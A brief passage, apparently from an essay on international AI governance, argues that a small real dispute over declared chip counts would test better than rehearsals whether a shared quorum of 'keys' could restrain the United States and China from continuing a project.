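Rehearsals can't show how a government would behave when its own project was about to be stopped. A small dispute with real consequences, such as a disagreement over how many chips one country had declared, would be better evidence. If the United States and China agreed in advance to let others decide it, and the loser complied, a quorum that included them could plausibly restrain them in a larger dispute. If neither would give up its vote even on a chip count, the keys would mainly restrain everyone else.
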